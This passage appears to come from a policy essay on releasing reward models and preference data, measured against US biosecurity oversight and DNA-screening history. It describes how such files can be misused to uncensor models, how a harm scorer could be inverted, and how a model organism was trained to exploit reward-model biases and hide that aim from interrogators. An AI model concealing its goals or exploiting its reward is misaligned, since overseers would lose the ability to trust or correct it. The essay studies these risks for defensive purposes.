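Under the 2012 policy, a project needed special review if it both involved a listed pathogen or toxin and might have one of the seven effects, most of which came from the Fink report. This test would have caught the H5N1 experiments before they began, and it catches few other projects. Holtcamp describes two surveys of research connected with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. One flagged 2.9% of 3,444 project summaries as possibly dual-use. The other flagged 1.6% of 734 laboratory registrations as possibly of serious concern, but on closer reading found none whose results anyone could readily use to harm the public. Ebright argued that overseeing such a small share of projects could not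 possibly bring science to a stop.

Epstein criticizes the 2012 policy for holding research that might start a pandemic to no higher standard than research with much milder risks. The 2013 framework was stricter. Before funding a project, officials had to be satisfied that no safer method could answer the same question and that the virus could evolve naturally. Epstein calls the second condition the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important. A pathogen that would never arise in nature is likely to threaten people only if it gets out of the research programme that created it.

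In 2014 government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The White House responded by pausing funding for work like the experiments behind the H5N1 dispute, though those experiments had nothing to do with the accidents. The pause lasted three years. One group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits objectively. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was safe and essential, and that nobody could accurately measure its benefits in advance because the results are often unexpected.

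The 2024 policy pleased people on both sides for a while. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the policy would subject more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier draft would have. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long called for tighter controls, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times*, but complained that the public would learn too little about what officials were reviewing. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, was also fairly positive, but thought the policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it. Epstein noticed that the policy no longer included the "No Blue Sky" principle.

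Biosafety officers had little time to learn how the policy worked. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied the officers' reactions to it, say it was introduced and then quickly rescinded. The executive order of May 2025 suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for new rules within months. By September, the deadlines had passed with nothing published, to the dismay of people who wanted tougher limits (Reason, 2025).

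The new rules arrived on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the seven effects but drops the list of 15 pathogens and toxins. It bars federal funding for work with any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of the effects and could seriously damage society. If an experiment merely has the potential to do so, a new independent body must review it first. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category, and those who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

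One of the seven effects is the re-creation of an extinct pathogen, so the government would presumably refuse to fund the 1918 reconstruction today. But the policy does little about publication. It suggests that journals consider a stricter review than usual for papers on potentially dangerous work, and ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office, says the policy is not meant to impede publishing. The ban also does not cover computer-only research, even if it uses software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor AI in biology instead.

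By mid-November the policy was only partly in operation. It gives agencies 120 days in one place and 180 in another to issue detailed instructions, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, keeps flagged projects paused until the agency sets its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still advises institutions to watch for that guidance. So the suspension that began in May 2025 appears to matter more for the flagged projects than the new review process does.

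The reactions were less friendly than in 2024. The NIH director welcomed the first explicit ban on research that could endanger American lives (*Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the categories are so broad that shutting down the research in them would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Lipsitch, quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, thought the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how agencies apply it.

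Screening proposals against a short list seems to have been the most successful of these measures. It took little effort, caught the right experiments, and left nearly all other researchers alone. Dropping the list of pathogens closes a loophole, since a dangerous new virus might not be on it, but it also means that many more scientists have to guess whether the rules apply to them. No version of the policy covers privately funded research directly, because the federal government has relied on its control of grants. Extending the rules to that research would require new regulations or a new law.

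### DNA orders, sensitive data and biological models

Someone with full instructions for making a virus still needs materials. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and since the mid-2000s companies that sell such DNA have voluntarily checked their customers' identities and orders. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes this history as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government.

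Federal requirements have been slow and changeable here too. The executive order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the government's screening framework. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) sent a letter asking whether they had done so. In November 2026 NIH issued instructions for a new national policy under which, from July 2027, the researchers it funds must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the screening rules. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress to require screening by law.

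AI can make screening harder. Screening software looks for sequences similar to known dangerous ones, but protein-design models can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks different and it may still work the same way. Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025. Working only on computers, they used public AI tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs, which missed many of them. Before publishing, the team told the suppliers privately and helped them improve their software. The improved programs caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

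The variants that still get through would be useful to an attacker, so the team put its sensitive data and some of its methods under managed access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, reviews requests. Applicants say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. The most hazardous parts are harder to get. An endowment pays for the service. *Science* accepted this arrangement as a condition of publishing the paper.

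This arrangement is very close to what the advisory board wanted for the H5N1 papers in 2011. It was easier to set up because an existing organisation was willing to do the vetting, and because the files are used mainly by a fairly small group of screening companies and specialists. The public article also included the main finding, so readers who didn't need the sequences lost little. The arrangement is only about a year old, so it's too early to tell whether the organisation will refuse the right people or whether an approved user will leak the files.

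Developers can also leave hazardous material out of a model's training data. The Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025, a model that learned to predict DNA sequences much as a language model learns to predict text. Its developers published the parameters, code and training data, but before training they had removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. As intended, the model did badly on sequences from those viruses.

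Black and colleagues tested this protection in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) and found that fine-tuning could partly reverse the exclusion, though the recovered abilities were weak. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting sequences from other human viruses that it hadn't seen, while fine-tuning on viruses that infect bacteria helped less. It also gained some ability to identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity, although that virus was not in the added data. It scored 0.6 on this task, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect answers give 1.

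The genomes used in this test were already in public databases, so leaving them out of Evo 2's training data could only make misuse take more work, not prevent it. The text filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested was harder to undo with further training.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a proposal in *Science*, would control new data instead of particular models. It sets out five "biosecurity data levels", by analogy with laboratory safety levels. Nearly all biological data would stay at the bottom level, with no restrictions. The higher levels would cover data from which a model could learn what makes a virus dangerous, such as measurements of how genetic changes affect its spread. People would need to pass stricter checks to get these data.

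Such data are expensive to produce and often have no public equivalent, so controlling them is more useful than controlling genomes that anyone can already download. But a model might be able to infer the restricted data from harmless data at a lower level, as with the chemical data that Campbell and colleagues censored. Controls would also delay vaccine researchers, who would need the most restricted data more than anyone and would have to wait for permission.

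### How far the comparison with reward data goes

Biologists moved their reviews to the start of a project partly because a finished paper is hard to contain, and partly because the experiment itself can cause an accident. A virologist can't find out how well an altered virus spreads without first making it. Training a reward model carries little of that risk, so a lab can train one, measure what other models learn from it, and delete it if the result is alarming. For reward models, review just before release can therefore be better informed than review at the proposal stage.

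Full harmful answers in a dataset, by contrast, are dangerous as soon as someone writes them. The company in Case B could have asked at the outset whether other developers needed complete answers to teach refusal, or only the requests and good refusals. Case C also calls for an early check, under a version of the "No Blue Sky" principle. If specialists grade thousands of attempts so that a lab can measure a danger, the lab may create a scorer that no attacker would otherwise have had. The lab should first check whether it could measure the danger with a test that leaves no reusable scorer.

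The United States enforces such reviews through government grants. That wouldn't work well for reward models, because companies such as NVIDIA pay for their own.

A short list would transfer better, especially one with two parts like the 2012 test. A release of reward data might need review if it covers a listed dangerous skill and also contains expert answers or expert judgements about that skill. Case A would pass. Anthropic's harmlessness data would pass too, because it touches on dangerous subjects but contains little expertise. Case B would need review if its requests concerned a listed skill, since a capable recent model wrote the answers. Case C would need review regardless. If the pattern in biology holds, the list would flag only a few percent of releases.

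Lists of hazardous research miss some cases. In 1943 a botany student, Arthur Galston, published a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner, and military researchers later used his findings to develop the defoliant Agent Orange. No sensible list would have included his thesis. A general quality scorer might likewise help someone cause harm in a way nobody expects. Replacing the list with a broad question about possible harm, as the US did in 2026, would catch more of these cases, but every university group that trains a reward model would be unsure whether it needed permission.

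Biology has a further safeguard that most uses of reward data lack, which is the difficulty of the physical work. Even after the H5N1 papers appeared in full, repeating the work required the virus, a high-security laboratory and people with years of practice. Holtcamp mentions the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried and failed to obtain and spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. Retraining a chatbot requires a graphics card and a few dollars, and if the aim is scam messages, propaganda or malicious code, the model's output may be all that is needed. A reward model for hazardous biology is an exception, because following the resulting model's advice would still require materials and laboratory work. Screening DNA orders would therefore reduce the danger from Case C even if the lab published its reward model, but it would do nothing about a reward model for hacking or persuasion.

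The cases also differ in what an attacker could use instead. In 2011 only two teams were known to have the details that the board wanted removed, and in 2013 one laboratory had the botulinum sequence, so withholding could make a real difference. Even then, an attacker had cruder options. The Rajneeshee cult, the only terrorist group then known to have used a biological agent in the United States, made 751 people ill in 1984 by putting salmonella on salad bars, which took no advanced research. Most public reward data is closer to the viral genomes missing from Evo 2, because someone who can't get BeaverTails can download an uncensored model or have a chatbot write new pairs. The specialists' grades in Case C are closer to the botulinum sequence, since one lab has them and replacing them would be slow and expensive.

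Someone would still have to check the users, and the H5N1 plan failed over who would do it. A biologist who asks for restricted data usually has an employer, a publication record and a biosafety committee, which help to show that the request is genuine. Many legitimate users of reward models are students, hobbyists or employees of very small companies, with nothing similar to show. Vetting every user of a dataset as popular as Anthropic's would be slow and easy to get round. A scorer for hazardous biology would have far fewer legitimate users, most of them at AI developers, government institutes and specialist laboratories. The non-profit that handles the protein-screening data already deals with some of these people, so it or a similar body could probably vet requests for a few files like Case C's, if someone arranged this before the first file was ready.

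## Benefits of release and the options between open and closed

Restricting a file keeps it from attackers, but also from people who would use it to study models or make them safer. Many people use published reward models and preference data for these purposes, and some of their work requires the files themselves.

### What openness has produced

Most of what outsiders know about the faults of reward models comes from open ones. Christian, Kirk and colleagues could discover that ordinary words for minority groups got very low scores only because they could run the reward models themselves. Revel and colleagues could measure how safety data changes a reward model because Anthropic had published the data.

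In 2023, Interconnects asked the leading companies to allow similar checks on their private reward models, partly because research had shown that ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influenced users' judgement. The post suggested that ChatGPT's reward model was probably inconsistent in the same way, which is plausible but hard to check without access to the reward model.

Public preference data also lets people see which values a developer is training in, though few people will read 40,000 pairs. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) describes a faster method, in which a language model reads 20 pairs and proposes rules that would explain the choices. Software then merges similar rules and tests them on other pairs, and another model turns the rules that pass into readable instructions.

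The shortcut works best on narrow datasets. For pairs of secure and vulnerable programs, a judge model identified the preferred answer 67% of the time with the rules and 45% without them. For technical questions from the website Stack Exchange, the rules lowered its accuracy slightly, from 74% to 69%. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the instructions scored 0.55, barely above chance, while DPO scored 0.70. One of the rules from that dataset was to give specific food recommendations and avoid "non-food items", which presumably came from one or two conversations in the sample. A short list of rules is therefore a poor substitute for a general dataset.

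BeaverTails is a good example of public harmful data making a model safer. Ji and colleagues built the dataset from questions in Anthropic's attack transcripts and answers written by Alpaca, a small model. They then used the dataset's helpfulness reward model and cost model to retrain Alpaca. The cost model correctly classified about 96% of new question-answer pairs as safe or unsafe. Training raised the helpfulness score while keeping the cost score low, and GPT-4 then compared the retrained model's answers with the original's.

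| Data used to train Alpaca | New model preferred for helpfulness | New model preferred for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, with separate scores for helpfulness and harm | 86% | 83% |
| New rankings by the same annotators on a single mixed scale | 65% | 69% |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | 65% | 66% |

The last two rows show similar results from similar training methods, so most of the first row's advantage seems to come from scoring helpfulness and harm separately. Unfortunately, a separate harm scorer is also what an attacker would most want to invert.

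The team's safety classifier lets a chatbot give a safe reply to an alarming question that an ordinary filter would block. But in a test with 140 hostile prompts, GPT-4's judgements matched those of human annotators more closely than the classifier's did. So even in 2023, defenders could get better judgements from a general model than from this specialised one, though probably at a higher price.

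The benefits of release should be judged at the margin, as the risks are. If a developer can easily get good safety data elsewhere, a new public dataset adds little. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) suggests that this is becoming true for some purposes. AI agents searched the literature, proposed ways to correct faults such as deception and sycophancy, and tested these corrections in training runs of about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. In a separate test, an agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults studied. Published recipes for open-weight models use 100 to 1,000 times as much data for alignment, although they aim at more than these ten faults.

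Those agents could make progress because they had benchmarks for checking whether a method worked. Anthropic reports that the best method also worked in a separate test with longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times larger. The team published its benchmarks and code. A small developer with access to a capable agent may now gain more from a good public test than from another 100,000 preference pairs, but a developer without such an agent still saves money by downloading the pairs.

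Some researchers need a faulty model to practise on. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams to investigate it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) replicated the model using Llama 3.3 70B and published the replica with its training data for other researchers to use.

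They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases, such as a fondness for answers that recommend films. Then they used DPO to favour answers that catered to all but five of these biases. The model exploited those five as well, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a set of habits. Training by imitation generalised less well. In attacks on refusals, by contrast, imitation was more reliable, so preference pairs may be more useful for instilling a subtle aim than for removing a safeguard.

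A last round of DPO taught the model to conceal its aim. An automated interrogator then almost never got it to confess, even when the interrogator already knew the aim. Two indirect methods, which had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, also failed almost completely. Examining the model's internal state was more promising. The team found a feature that became active when the model exploited a bias, but it also responded to unrelated technical text. They don't know whether it would have led an investigator to the model's aim.

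This release is fairly safe because the model's behaviors are harmless, such as adding chocolate to recipes and recommending films unprompted. Researchers can use it to study concealment without endangering anyone. The training pairs could help someone else teach a model to hide its aims, but language models wrote the answers in them, so an attacker could produce similar pairs without the release.

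### How developers decided

When Anthropic published its attack transcripts in 2022, an appendix to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* listed arguments for and against release. The most concrete argument for release was the cost of producing the data. Crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Since many researchers couldn't afford that, the team considered the dataset a public good. It also hoped to encourage other companies to share what they learned from such attacks, and noted that researchers had made wide use of a smaller public collection.

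The first argument against release is that, as the team admitted, people could use the data to "explicitly train harmful agents". Critics might also quote the worst examples to embarrass the company, readers might find the text upsetting, and attackers might discover weaknesses in models already in use. Personal information was another concern, because the team had found a cluster of 916 attacks that tried to extract it and knew that its automatic filter would miss some cases.

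The team read a sample of the data and consulted academics and people at three companies that deployed language models. Those consulted generally thought release would help. The team decided that the benefits to research outweighed the potential harm, but regretted deciding "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such questions. The paper also mentions a researcher who had trained a chatbot on 4chan posts and put it online that June. That case shows the danger was real, but also that people could already build an offensive chatbot from public text.

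The appendix has no estimate of how much the transcripts would help an attacker compared with such alternatives. The team did say it wasn't sure its crowdworkers had the expertise to judge answers about weapons or drugs, which makes the transcripts a poor source of technical instructions.

Anthropic did not release the harmlessness classifier that scored the transcripts. Withholding it probably achieved little, because anyone could train a rough copy using the scores included with the transcripts and Anthropic's preference data, which contains comparisons from the same kind of attack. The documentation says that nobody should use the data to make models more harmful, but Anthropic published the data without any means of enforcing this.

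Ji and colleagues reached the same decision a year later with a shorter explanation. They acknowledged that someone could "theoretically" use BeaverTails to train a malicious assistant, condemned any such use, and published the dataset under the CC BY-NC 4.0 licence, which forbids commercial use. Researchers now regularly use BeaverTails as attack material, so the risk has turned out to be practical.

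Machine-learning conferences now ask authors about such risks. NeurIPS, one of the largest, uses a checklist to ask whether a paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. It suggests usage restrictions or safety filters, and asks for a good-faith effort because effective safeguards are hard to provide.

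Two recent papers on steering models with preferences or rewards answered "not applicable". Krishnan and colleagues explained that they didn't expect their work to carry a high risk of misuse. That seems fair, although someone could reverse the labels on the paper's pairs of secure and vulnerable programs to get rules for writing vulnerable code.

The other paper, *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026), presents a way to use a reward to steer a model without retraining it. In one experiment, the method needed 20% to 40% fewer queries to the model than picking the best of several answers. Under "broader impacts", the team calls the ability to steer commercial models dual-use. Under "safeguards", they answer "not applicable" because their own trained models aren't open to misuse, even though the technique is.

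These answers fit the question, which is about released files rather than methods, and Madhow and colleagues released no new files. Two papers are too few to show how common such answers are. But the checklist's examples don't include reward models or preference data, so someone publishing either could easily give the same answer without considering inversion or label reversal.

### What each option stops and costs

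A developer who is worried about a file has several choices besides publishing all of it or none.

| Option | What it can prevent | Main cost | Most suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing harmful answers | People reading or imitating them | Less material for training filters | Safety datasets with expert answers, such as Case B |
| Restrictive licence | Misuse by people who respect licences | Shuts out some legitimate companies | Stating the intended use |
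| Vetted download | Casual misuse | Staff to check users; delays for researchers | Expert scorers with few users, such as Case C |
| Scoring through an interface | Direct copying of the file; unnoticed large-scale use | Nobody outside can study the internals | Audits of private reward models |
| Delay | Misuse before a test or defence is ready | Slower research | Files awaiting a particular test |
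| Full withholding | All direct use, unless the file leaks | No outside checks; others pay to recreate the work | Scorers that prove able to pass on a dangerous skill |

**Removing harmful answers** works best when the answers contain expertise. In Case B, the company could publish its 20,000 requests and refusals without the complete harmful answers, so an attacker would find no expert instructions in the data. Other developers could still train models to imitate the refusals. If they wanted pairs for DPO, they could have a weaker model write the bad answers.

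Removal does much less to stop people from uncensoring a model. HarmRLVR needed only prompts, and the ten pairs that Yoon and colleagues used contained nothing harmful. Screening can also miss harmful data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that harmful training data can pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. This matters most to developers who accept data from strangers.

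**A licence** is easy to add, but people planning a crime will ignore it. The non-commercial licence on BeaverTails mainly affects honest companies. A start-up that wants to make its chatbot safer can't use the data in a product without permission, though small developers like this may benefit most from free safety data. Anthropic's permissive licence avoids this problem and is probably no worse at deterring criminals.

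**Vetted download** lets approved researchers retrain a reward model and examine its internal state, as Puri and Prakash did. But a single approved user can leak the file, so this option suits Case C material, such as the hazardous protein data, much better than a popular general dataset.

**Scoring through an interface** lets users submit answers and get scores back without receiving the reward model. The provider can see what people submit and cut off anyone who sends thousands of answers about nerve agents. It can also correct mistakes. Casper and colleagues point out that when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI could restore the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month.

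Limiting the number of scores per user, the obvious safeguard, can hurt auditors more than attackers. Suppose a lab allows each user 10,000 scores a month. An attacker could score 12 versions of each persuasive message and keep the best, which gives more than 800 messages a month. Repeating the audit by Christian, Kirk and colleagues would take over a year for one question on one reward model, because each question needs at least 128,000 scores. The lab would have to give trusted auditors a higher limit, so it would need to vet them anyway.

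Giving users less precise scores wouldn't help much either. The training algorithm in HarmRLVR needs only a rough ranking of the answers to each prompt, and a user who collects enough rankings can train a copy of the scorer. Interconnects suggested that fear of copying by competitors might be one reason labs didn't offer such interfaces, though it also said that reward models carried less commercial risk than the language models themselves.

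An interface also rules out the kind of research that worked best on the model Sheshadri and colleagues released. Questioning that model revealed almost nothing, but examining its internal state turned up a clue. It was a language model trained to produce responses that reward models score highly, not a reward model itself, but hidden faults in a reward model could be equally hard to find from its scores alone.

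**Delay** makes most sense when there is something definite to wait for, which in Case C could be the specialists' blind comparison. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged release, in which developers give partial access first and watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. With a reward model, a lab could offer an interface to a few auditors, then downloads to vetted users, and then a public file if nothing alarming turned up.

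Delaying a release without a specific reason can make some files safer to publish and others more dangerous. A general safety dataset becomes safer to publish over time because chatbots get better at writing substitutes for it. An expert scorer may become more dangerous as open-weight models improve, so a lab that delays Case C's release for a year should repeat its test with newer models before publishing.

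**Full withholding** is already normal for the leading companies' reward models. One drawback is that developers duplicate work. If ten developers each recreated Anthropic's attack transcripts at 2022 prices, they would spend at least $600,000 on crowdworkers. Withholding also protects less than it appears to when the developer publishes the finished chat model, because an attacker can use that as a judge model.

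A company that withholds its preference data could still publish a readable summary of what the data rewards, using a method like that of Krishnan and colleagues. The public could then debate some of the company's choices without anyone being given a training set. A summary of a broad dataset would be incomplete, and a summary of data about a dangerous skill could contain useful advice, so the company would need to check the summary before releasing it.

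### What current law covers

The main AI laws focus on general-purpose models and the companies that develop them. They mostly miss reward models and preference data.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, defined as those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a rough test, under which a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A reward model that outputs only a number fails this test, whatever its size. A generative reward model that writes out its reasoning might pass, because it is a full language model.

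Even if a reward model passes the test, the Act exempts most open-source releases from part of the required documentation. Providers still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act doesn't require anyone to review a preference dataset for misuse before posting it online. If anything, the summary requirement leads developers to disclose more about the data they use.

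California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning. The models must also be designed for general output, which again excludes simple scorers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to developers of frontier models. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by The Paypers, the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. California already requires published frameworks and allows 15 days for incident reports.

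A company could use its framework to explain how it decides whether to publish reward models, but neither law appears to require this. A university that released the scorer in Case A, or even the one in Case C, would almost certainly fall outside both laws.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 could reach further, because they list 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. The final wording will determine whether a reward model counts. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports, AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. BeaverTails, which comes from Peking University, should therefore be exempt.

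The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. If a Chinese lab's reward model fell under the controls, the lab might need a licence to send the file abroad but not to score foreign users' answers through an interface. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk newsletter, October 2026) adds that exporters must register listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.
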